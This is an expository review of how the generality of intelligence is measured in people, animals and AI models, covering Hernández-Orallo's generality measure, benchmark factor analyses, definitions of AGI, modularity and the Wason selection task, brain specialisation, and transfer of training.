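A general factor describes differences within a group, whereas breadth is a property of one individual. Suppose a hundred chess programs, ranging from weak to strong, play ten variants of chess. The strong programs would win at all ten and the weak ones would lose, so the general factor would be very large, even though none of them could do anything but play chess. Suppose instead that a hundred identical people can each do nearly anything. Their scores wouldn't differ, so there would be no general factor.

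Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a measure of generality for one individual that didn't depend on anyone else's results. They couldn't just measure how much a person's scores vary between tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. In their example, two agents both average 62.5 per cent over six tasks. One gets a middling score on every task, so it appears more general, but it fails every question of one kind. The other fails two tasks completely, but only because they are hard.

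They therefore define a fully general agent as one that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Their reasoning is that an agent with limited resources should master easy tasks before hard ones if all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarding. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, then

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

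and generality is 1/S. They also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. Three invented agents have the same capability but differ greatly in generality:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only tasks of difficulty 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

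This measure depends on how steadily success falls as tasks get harder, unlike Goertzel's intellectual breadth, which depends on how evenly competence is spread across contexts. The measure has a practical advantage, because if a general agent can solve one task, we can predict that it will solve any easier one.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In a test of 496 people on 23 mazes, the average rescaled generality was 0.31, and 13 per cent scored below zero because they did worse on the easier mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, yet some individuals were very general, so a population can contain general individuals without having a dominant general factor.

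In a test that asked 48 people and 12 programs to complete series of letters, the people averaged 0.45. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had very high capability but were less general than most people. They could solve difficult series that followed such progressions but failed on simple ones that followed another pattern. But in a benchmark for agents that learn from rewards, a group of simple learning programs was more general than a group of people with similar capability.

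Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 odours showed little generality, because their success hardly depended on the number of odours. The researchers who ran the original experiment had already suspected that this task doesn't measure working memory in the human sense.

Spearman had suggested that g matters less among abler people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested a version of this idea and mostly found no loss of generality at high capability. The correlation between generality and capability was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for people completing letter series. It was 0.92 in an object recognition test that compared people, macaques and neural networks, though the researchers suspect that the test's design produced much of that correlation. The correlation was negative only for a set of 419 programs that classified irises by petal and sepal size.

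The irises also illustrate the measure's main weakness, which is that someone has to choose a scale of difficulty. One scale was based on how many similar flowers belonged to a different species, and another on how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. Switching scales changed which program was the most general.

The measure also applies only to the tasks in the test. An engine that solves every chess problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it gets the measure's maximum score on a test of chess problems. Comparing the engine with a person across all tasks would require a single scale of difficulty for chess, cooking and conversation.

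### General factors among AI models

Researchers have applied factor analysis to AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed only 29 language models and found three factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Later analyses have found one dominant factor.

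| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

A general factor among models is easy to explain without a general mechanism. Newer models are better at almost everything, and developers train models on much the same text. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the trend explains only part of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor general achievement because they thought it resembled acquired knowledge more than fluid reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing and that testers need more varied ones.

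Krakauer argues that models have recently begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months, and 64 per cent after September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. He warns that the samples are small. The last group has only four models, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

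He also finds that most of the correlations turn negative once the general factor is removed, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. But his five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores nearly sum to zero, and the average correlation between benchmarks has to be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Hard mathematics still correlates with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic still correlates with writing code.

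*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy between models and people taking tests mathematical rather than cognitive. This seems right, and the example of the chess programs applies too. A strong general factor among language models means that the model best at one benchmark is usually good at the others. It doesn't measure how much any of them can do outside the benchmarks.

### A list of human abilities as a definition

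The CHC model also provides a list of abilities for testing a single machine. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They leave out physical skills and senses such as touch and smell, and divide the rest into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. Testers give the AI tasks modelled on psychologists' tests for people.

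| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The definition is usefully explicit. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Nvidia's Jensen Huang nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave a definition or a test when they suggested in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. A fixed list also stops developers from choosing only the tasks that suit their system.

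Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason, since a system that can't retain anything can still get nine points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions using a plain average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would instead give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero.

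A harder problem is that the list comes from correlations among people. As with IQ tests and ARC, a machine may have one ability without the others that accompany it in people, and its abilities may not divide into these ten. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this by testing each ability separately, so that none has to stand in for another. But Chollet's extreme generalisation requires a system to cope with new conditions, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that breadth in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires only that a system cover the listed domains.

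The published scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5. Todd (2026), in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought that lasting memory needed a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering would probably deal with the rest. Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028.

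Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, propose a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They argue that earlier efforts leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their ten faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. They don't propose a total score, and good tests for several of the faculties don't yet exist.

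Percentiles make the results easy to understand, but they bring back the dependence on a population that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to avoid. If people became better at a task, an AI system's score on it would fall even though the system hadn't changed.

### Generality without intelligence, and the case against one scale

Some researchers would rather measure generality and drop the word "intelligence". *On the Measure of a Model* argues that testers needn't assume that one hidden property called intelligence explains success. It also argues that intelligence tests for AI measure something less useful, and shows as evidence that models' results on ARC differ considerably from their ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is fair evidence that neither score can replace the other, but popularity with voters isn't an obvious standard for general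 competence either.

Its proposal has problems of its own. It first defines generality as average performance across a set of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is. That leaves the choice of tasks and weights as open as it was for Goertzel. It then argues that an average isn't enough, because a system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. For this it turns to the generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but changes the formula to

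S² = ∫ (h − average difficulty of the tasks solved)² ψ(h) dh

Under this version, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets the same generality score as one that solves only tasks of difficulty 5 to 10. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets a lower score than either. The original formula is better for this purpose.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) also examine whether a single scale of intelligence makes sense. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, they contrast realists, who think intelligence is one capacity that systems have to different degrees, with pluralists, who think there are many capacities with no common measure. They count Legg and Hutter as realists because their formula adds up results from all environments.

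Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can reply that both methods are approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the person making the comparison.

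Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The ant example shows that no single method is best everywhere for an animal with limited resources. We can still compare how well an ant and a pigeon find their way home across a stated mixture of deserts and forests, although the result will depend on the mixture.

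## Specialised mechanisms in human reasoning and perception

Either one general mechanism or many specialised ones could produce the correlations between test scores. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence in reasoning experiments, brain scans and the effects of brain damage. They disagree about how much of the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms, which each handle one kind of content, such as faces or grammar.

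### Fodor's modules

In a 1983 book, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on specialised systems he called modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that he thought modules typically have. For example, a module is fast, usually taking less than half a second. It works automatically, so an English speaker can't hear spoken English as mere noise. It handles a narrow range of inputs, and damage can disable it while leaving the rest of the mind largely intact.

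Fodor considered encapsulation the most important feature of a module. An encapsulated module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. Someone who measures the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer.

Fodor thought that reasoning, unlike perception, isn't encapsulated, because almost anything a person knows can bear on what to believe. Someone deciding whether to accept a friend's excuse for being late might consider the trains, the weather and the friend's character. Fodor was pessimistic about what this meant for psychology, since he thought that the more widely a mental process draws on knowledge, the less anyone understands it.

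Even perception may be less encapsulated, or closed to a person's other knowledge, than Fodor supposed. Some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which suggests that childhood experience affects how people see the lines. An encapsulated module could still explain this if it develops differently in different surroundings. Speech is harder to reconcile with encapsulation. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange. The meaning of the sentence seems to affect which word they hear, so encapsulation is probably a matter of degree.

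### The argument for many mechanisms

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, took specialisation much further. Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, argue that people have separate evolved mechanisms for hundreds or perhaps thousands of kinds of problem, including choosing food, finding a mate and avoiding snakes. Each mechanism counts as specialised because natural selection shaped it for a particular problem, even if it isn't encapsulated in Fodor's sense.

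Cosmides and Tooby start from the fact that success means different things in different domains. They imagine an engineer who designs a woman and gives her only the standards people use to choose nutritious food. If she used them to choose a partner, she would pick a goat's cheese pizza or a giant chocolate bar. She can't learn what a good partner is from her surroundings, so Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people must have evolved a separate standard for each such domain.

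Combinatorial explosion is the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a system considers more factors. Suppose an animal falls ill after a day in which thirty things happened to it. If any combination of them could be the cause, the animal has more than a billion combinations to consider. An animal that suspects only the unfamiliar foods it ate recently might have two or three to consider.

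Rats have expectations of this kind. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that the researchers later made ill avoided the flavour, while rats that received electric shocks avoided water that came with the lights and clicks. Both groups had experienced the same flavour, lights and clicks, but they connected illness with taste and pain with sights and sounds.

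Finally, natural selection spreads useful expectations, because animals born with them learn faster and so leave more offspring. An expectation that helps with food may be useless or misleading with snakes, so selection should favour separate mechanisms for different problems. Cosmides and Tooby add that a mind with more of these mechanisms can solve more problems. This reverses the common view that people are flexible because they have fewer instincts than other animals.

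The no-free-lunch theorems support part of this argument. They imply that a learner with no built-in expectations has no reason to predict one thing rather than another. Cosmides and Tooby likewise hold that no design is the most intelligent everywhere, because the best design depends on the mix of problems it will face. They also consider computing time, which the theorems leave out, and propose where the expectations come from.

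The theorems don't show that each domain needs its own mechanism. A single expectation, such as a preference for simple patterns, can help with many kinds of problem. Different standards of success don't require different ways of learning. Evolution could build in separate rewards for eating and finding a mate, with a single learning process for both. AlphaZero used one procedure to learn three games, although each had different winning positions.

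The philosopher Richard Samuels raised two further objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. A general system could consult a library of specialised knowledge instead of needing a separate device for each problem. It could also have access to most of what the person knows without causing a combinatorial explosion, just as someone can use a library without reading every book in it. Given these objections, Cosmides and Tooby still have a good case that people need a lot of built-in guidance, but a much weaker case that this guidance takes the form of hundreds of mechanisms.

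### The Wason selection task

The best-known evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. In one version, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

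The answer is A and 7. The A breaks the rule if it has an odd number on its back, and the 7 breaks it if it has a vowel. The 4 can't break the rule, because the rule allows even numbers to go with consonants too. Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, report that typically fewer than 10 per cent of college students get this right. Many choose A and 4.

Some rules about everyday matters are much easier to test. In a 1972 study, British participants imagined sorting mail and checking that every sealed envelope had a fivepenny stamp. Eighty-one per cent chose correctly, compared with 15 per cent of the same people when the rule was about letters and numbers. But the postal rule didn't help Americans, who had never lived under such a regulation. Many psychologists concluded that people solve the puzzle by remembering cases in which someone broke the rule.

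Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed instead that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without giving something in return or meeting its requirement. She reasoned that cooperation for mutual benefit could not have evolved unless people could spot cheats. To separate the effect of cheat detection from that of familiarity, she invented rules that nobody could have met before. One was that if a man eats cassava root, his face must be tattooed.

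In one story, the rule entitled only men with tattoos to cassava root, a rationed benefit. In another, the same rule only described a fact, and the story suggested that men with and without tattoos lived where different foods grew. Twenty-four Harvard undergraduates took part in each experiment. The cheating rule was a law of the tribe in the first experiment and a private bargain in the second. The table gives the percentage who chose the logically correct cards.

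| Rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, about a benefit and its requirement | 75 | 71 |
| Unfamiliar, purely descriptive | 21 | 25 |
| Abstract | 25 | 29 |
| Familiar, purely descriptive | 46 | 38 |

Familiarity can't explain these results, since students did better with a strange law about cassava root than with a rule about ordinary travel. But stories about benefits might simply help people think logically. Cosmides tested this by switching the two halves of the rule, so that it read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The switch changes which cards are logically correct to choose, but not which cards could reveal a cheat.

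| Card | Logic, original rule | Logic, switched rule | Search for cheats, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava root | Turn | Leave | Turn |
| Eats something else | Leave | Turn | Leave |
| Has a tattoo | Leave | Turn | Leave |
| Has no tattoo | Turn | Leave | Turn |

With the switched rule, 67 per cent of the students in one experiment and 75 per cent in another chose the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. Only 4 per cent in the first experiment and none in the second gave the logical answer. With the descriptive and abstract rules, almost nobody chose the corresponding pair of cards. The students were not applying logic more successfully, because logic would have led them to the other two cards.

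### Permission rules and relevance

Cheng and Holyoak had already offered an explanation that didn't require a mechanism for cheats. They proposed that people learn general rules, called pragmatic reasoning schemas, from everyday experience with permission, obligation and cause. The permission schema has four rules:

- If someone takes the action, the person must meet the condition.
- If someone doesn't take the action, the person needn't meet the condition.
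- If someone meets the condition, the person may take the action.
- If someone doesn't meet the condition, the person must not take the action.

Someone who recognises a rule about permission knows to check people who have taken the action and people who haven't met the condition. *Evoking the Permission Schema* (Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak, 1993) places such rules between logic, which applies to any subject, and memories of particular cases.

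In one of Cheng and Holyoak's experiments, giving a reason for an unfamiliar regulation raised the success rate from under 60 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. In another, participants checked an abstract regulation that required anyone taking "action A" to meet "precondition P" first. Sixty-one per cent chose correctly, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the instructions explained the regulation twice, in different words, but explained the rule about letters and numbers only once.

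The permission schema can also explain the results for the switched rule. If the story has convinced people that a man must have a tattoo to eat cassava root, the schema leads them to check the man who is eating it and the man without a tattoo, whatever the order of the words in the rule. So the switched rule is strong evidence against logic as the explanation, but not against schemas.

Cosmides therefore compared permission rules that granted a benefit with ones that didn't, and found that people did much better with the first kind. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that she had reduced their theory to permission alone, when it also covered obligations and causes. Other experimenters found that people also did well with safety rules, such as having to wear rubber gloves when clearing up spilt blood, which involve no exchange. Evolutionary psychologists attributed these results to a separate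 mechanism for managing hazards. That may be right, but their theory is difficult to refute if they add a mechanism whenever people do well with a new kind of rule.

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) attributed the results to how people understand language. They argued that people take a rule to mean whatever makes it relevant in context, then choose the cards that bear directly on that meaning. On this account, people given letters and numbers take the rule to suggest that some cards have both a vowel and an even number, so they turn over A and 4. People choose correctly when the context makes them read the rule as denying or forbidding something, such as eating cassava root without a tattoo.

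Sperber and his colleagues used this account to write easy versions that had nothing to do with permission or exchange. In one, a journalist investigates a sect whose leader, accused of having virgins artificially inseminated, replies that if a woman in the sect has a child, she has had sex. Of the 27 students tested, 78 per cent chose the correct cards in this version and 26 per cent did so in a version with letters and numbers.

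The sect story differed from the abstract puzzle in many ways, so their next experiment kept the setting almost constant. Two clerks in Padua sort applications from people who want to look after visiting children. In the first version, one clerk doubts that bachelors would be interested and bets that if a volunteer is male, he is married. In the second, she says that dark-haired men love children and bets that if a volunteer is male, he is dark-haired. The correct cards are the man and the unmarried volunteer in the first version, and the man and the fair-haired volunteer in the second. Sixty-five per cent of one group solved the marriage version, and 16 per cent of another group solved the hair version.

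Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) answered that specialised mechanisms take over before general comprehension can determine the result. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, rejected this and argued that psychologists had greatly overestimated the task's value for studying inference. They objected more to the test than to the idea of specialised mechanisms. Sperber had himself proposed that the whole mind might be modular, which he calls an "extremist thesis" in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001).

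Later experiments tested whether detecting cheaters takes effort. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013) reports that doing a second task at the same time made other versions of the puzzle harder, but not the version about social exchange. An automatic mechanism would produce this result, though people also understand most sentences without noticeable effort.

Evidence from brain damage weakly suggests that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues described a patient, R.M., who solved 70 per cent of puzzles about safety rules but only 39 per cent of puzzles about social exchange. Damage to general reasoning should have affected both. However, R.M. had other social difficulties, so the injury may have affected something broader than detecting cheats.

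In the Padua experiment, people easily solved the puzzle when nobody could be cheating. Success on the task is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism for detecting cheats, though the experiment doesn't rule one out. The evidence for specialisation is much stronger in perception.

### Brain regions for faces

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned the brains of 15 people looking at pictures. In 12 of them, an area on the underside of the brain was more active for faces than for common objects. It also responded more to faces than to houses or hands. The researchers called it the fusiform face area.

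A brain scan averages the activity of a very large number of cells, so an area that favours faces might contain many cells that don't. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues recorded single cells in a similar area in macaques. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97 per cent strongly preferred faces. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues electrically stimulated the face area of an awake patient's brain. The patient said that the face of the person in front of him had changed into someone else's, while stimulation hardly changed how other objects looked. The area therefore contributes to seeing faces, rather than merely being active when someone sees one.

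Evidence from brain damage also supports the view that face recognition relies on specialised mechanisms. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, sometimes including their own family's, yet some of them recognise other things fairly well. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described the reverse case of a man, C.K., who had great difficulty recognising objects but recognised upright faces normally. If faces were merely harder to recognise than objects, damage could impair face recognition alone but not object recognition alone.

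The fusiform face area may not have evolved specifically for faces. In 2000 Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found that it also responds when car experts see cars and when birdwatchers see birds. It may therefore help people tell very similar things apart, which nearly everyone learns to do with faces. The responses to cars and birds are weaker than those to faces, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

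Specialised brain areas can also develop through learning. People who can read have an area that responds especially to written words, in much the same place whatever the language, although writing is too recent for this area to have evolved for reading. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face areas, although they did develop areas for hands. A specialised area in an adult brain therefore doesn't show that a mechanism evolved for that purpose. Evolution may instead have produced a tendency to look at certain things and a brain layout that suits certain kinds of learning.

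### The multiple-demand network

Other parts of the brain become more active as many different kinds of task get harder. The neuroscientist John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network. They are patches in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and the upper back of the brain.

Early studies averaged scans from different people, which can make neighbouring areas seem to overlap. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher avoided this by analysing each person's brain separately. They compared harder and easier versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring distracting information. The same areas responded across the tasks, and some lay next to areas that respond only to language. The brain therefore contains both specialised and general areas.

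Studies of patients with brain damage can help test whether the network is necessary for reasoning, which these scans don't show. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the brain. Patients who had lost more of the network had a greater loss of fluid reasoning, but the amount of damage elsewhere didn't predict that loss. In 2018 Woolgar and colleagues compared the network with the language areas. Damage to the network predicted loss of fluid reasoning, while damage to the language areas predicted loss of verbal fluency, which was tested by asking patients to list words of a given kind. Neither kind of damage predicted the other loss.

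This is the best physical evidence for something general in human intelligence, and it may help to explain g. But the network could contain several mechanisms that most hard tasks happen to need, which would fit process overlap theory. Individual cells within a patch may also do different jobs in different tasks.

Duncan proposes that the network divides a complex problem into parts and directs attention to each in turn, much as the General Problem Solver set subgoals. In 2017 he and his colleagues tested this with puzzles that were trivial once their parts were separated. People with low fluid reasoning scores did badly when the parts appeared together in one figure, but far better when the layout separated them. If Duncan is right, the general part of the mind is also specialised in one sense, because it does one job that nearly every difficult task requires.

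### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which relies on mechanisms suited to a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which uses temporary or local facts to reach a goal. A bison finds food with mechanisms that work much the same way wherever bison live. A San hunter in southern Africa may use arrows tipped with poison from the larvae of one local beetle, and people could not have evolved a mechanism for that beetle.

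They call it an enigma that evolution could produce improvisation, since selection can act only on conditions that recur over many generations. Part of their answer is that a mind can bundle many specialised mechanisms and use them to guide more general ones. The specialised mechanisms narrow the possibilities, so a general method such as logic has less to search. A situation can also be new as a whole even though every element in it is familiar. For example, someone can think of the same man as a physical object, an animal, a son or a person with beliefs, and combining these views suggests different ways of dealing with him.

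Local facts are also dangerous to rely on outside the conditions in which they hold. The mushrooms here may be edible while similar ones three miles away are poisonous. Cosmides and Tooby therefore think that people have a "scope syntax", a set of mechanisms that record where, when and for whom each piece of information is true. This syntax also lets people imagine things without believing them. A parent who pictures a knife near the edge of a counter can work out that a toddler might reach it, without storing a false memory of an injury.

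They admit that probably nobody has a full account of how improvisation works. Their proposal implies that people should struggle with problems whose elements are truly new, and they think people do. This is hard to test because one can describe almost any new thing as a combination of old ones. Scope syntax also fits poorly with the claim that the mind is mostly specialised, since keeping track of where information applies is useful for every subject.

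Fodor's objection, known as the input problem, is that a mind containing only specialised modules would still need something to send each problem to the right one. Whatever decides that a situation is a social exchange and not a hazard or a courtship must consider all three, so it can't be specialised for any one of them. The objection has some force in the cassava root case, because an exchange has no distinctive look or sound. Cosmides's students had to understand a whole story before they could tell that the rule was about an exchange.

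The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied in 2005 that the mind doesn't need a central router. In his model, perceptual systems put their results in a shared workspace, and each specialised mechanism reacts only to results that fit it, as an enzyme reacts only with molecules of the right shape. This answers the objection about routing, but the workspace has to hold information about every subject, so his model still includes at least one general part. *Moderately Massive Modularity*, by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, argues that the mind is massively but not wholly modular.

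*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) draws on Cosmides and Tooby but divides the mind differently. It describes general intelligence as a large system of interdependent specialised parts. Many of these parts specialise in an internal function, such as forming memories or concepts, rather than in a problem in the outside world. Yudkowsky compares them to the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen rather than being an organ for chasing prey. Losing the heart stops the whole body instead of just making a person a less versatile hunter.

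This picture explains how a system made of specialised parts can be general, since no part has to solve a whole problem. It also fits the evidence from the brain better than a collection of separate problem-solvers. The multiple-demand network seems to contribute one function to many tasks, and Yudkowsky suggested that the brain's machinery for processing faces might also help people develop other kinds of fine visual expertise.

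Yudkowsky used this picture to criticise AI research, which he thought suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. A neural network could learn many kinds of task, but he called such methods generic rather than general because each was a tool, not a complete mind. He later argued against Hanson that architecture matters more than content. The two positions are compatible, because a design can have many parts and still be far smaller than everything the system learns.

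His advice to designers has fared less well than his description of the brain. Large language models acquired their wide competence mainly through a generic method, training one large network to predict text, and nobody designed separate parts for memory, concepts or deliberation. General intelligence may still need specialised parts, since training can produce them inside a network without anyone planning them.

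## How far human training transfers to other tasks

Definitions based on learning usually describe intelligence as the ability to learn and generalise. Psychologists can test generalisation in people by training them on one task and measuring whether they improve at another, an effect called transfer. Transfer is near if the tasks are alike, such as geometry and calculus, and far if they have little in common, such as chess and mathematics.

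### Identical elements

Around 1900, many teachers believed that subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind as a whole. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea on six people in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). The participants estimated the areas of paper shapes, practised on rectangles while checking the true area after each guess, and then estimated the original shapes again.

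By the end of practice, the six people's average error on the practice rectangles was about 2 square centimetres. On similar rectangles without the checking, their average error fell from 14 to 7. On triangles, circles and other shapes of the same sizes, it fell only from about 18 to 14, and two of the six got worse.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements". They called the mind "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". In their experiment on estimating areas, the person who improved most on shapes they had not practised had noticed a habit of guessing too low, and correcting for it helped with every shape.

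A study of six people without a comparison group is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The theory is also vague about what counts as an element. Correcting one's own bias is a fairly abstract habit, and if elements can be that abstract, the theory permits a lot of transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had tested only how well people did at the second task. Practice at one task might still help people learn another faster.

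### Chess positions and strings of digits

Chess masters can look at a position for five seconds and rebuild most of it from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, compared a master, a good club player and a beginner. When they saw positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

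Chase and Simon proposed that chess masters remember positions by seeing familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Someone who can hold only about five things in mind can still remember 20 pieces if each of the five is a group of four. On this account, a master has an ordinary memory and a huge stock of chess patterns, usually estimated at about 50,000. The patterns are very specific, since players remember a position less well if it is a mirror image of a real one.

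Stronger chess players remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, whose result textbooks repeated for decades, although it was partly due to chance in a sample of three people. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five in real positions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage in other fields. This small advantage fits the chunk theory well, because someone who knows thousands of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance.

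Experts in mathematics show much the same pattern. Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical expertise*, compared 115 experts with 109 other people of similar age and education. The experts remembered structured mathematical material better and were more creative in mathematics, but they were no more creative in general.

Comparisons of this kind can't separate the effects of practice from the talents experts started with. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, avoided this problem by following one student from the start of his training. They read him random digits, one a second, and he repeated them in order. He could repeat seven digits at first, which is normal, and about 80 after more than 250 hours of practice over two years.

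The student, named in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as Steve Faloon, told the researchers on the fourth day that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day he began to turn digits into running times, which he knew well as a long-distance runner. 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that couldn't be times, so 1943 was "near the end of World War II". A less motivated student who never found such a system hardly improved and gave up after a couple of weeks.

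Two years of practice had improved Faloon's memory for digits, but his span for random consonants was still about seven. He had, however, acquired the digit skill by applying his knowledge of athletics to an unrelated task. He could probably have learned to remember letters too, though he would have needed a different code.

### Brain training and the choice of control group

One student and a few chess players can't show how common far transfer is. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a much larger trial, run with the BBC, in which 11,430 people trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, and another practised memory, attention and arithmetic, as in commercial brain-training games. A third group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups improved at the games they played, but did not gain meaningfully more than the third group on other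 tests. At the memory group's rate of improvement, remembering one extra digit would have taken almost four years of training.

Owen's trial required as little as ten minutes of training three times a week, or three hours in all. *Online games training aging brains* argues that the trial's negative conclusion may be too strong, partly because many participants did little of the training. The paper's own study of older people found a modest gain in reasoning, but none on measures of working memory, divided attention or switching between tasks. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports a three-month trial with 103 older adults, who got better at the games in a commercial app but at nothing else the researchers tested.

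Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, studied 60,222 people and found that those who said they did brain training had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because people worried about their memory may be more likely to take up brain training.

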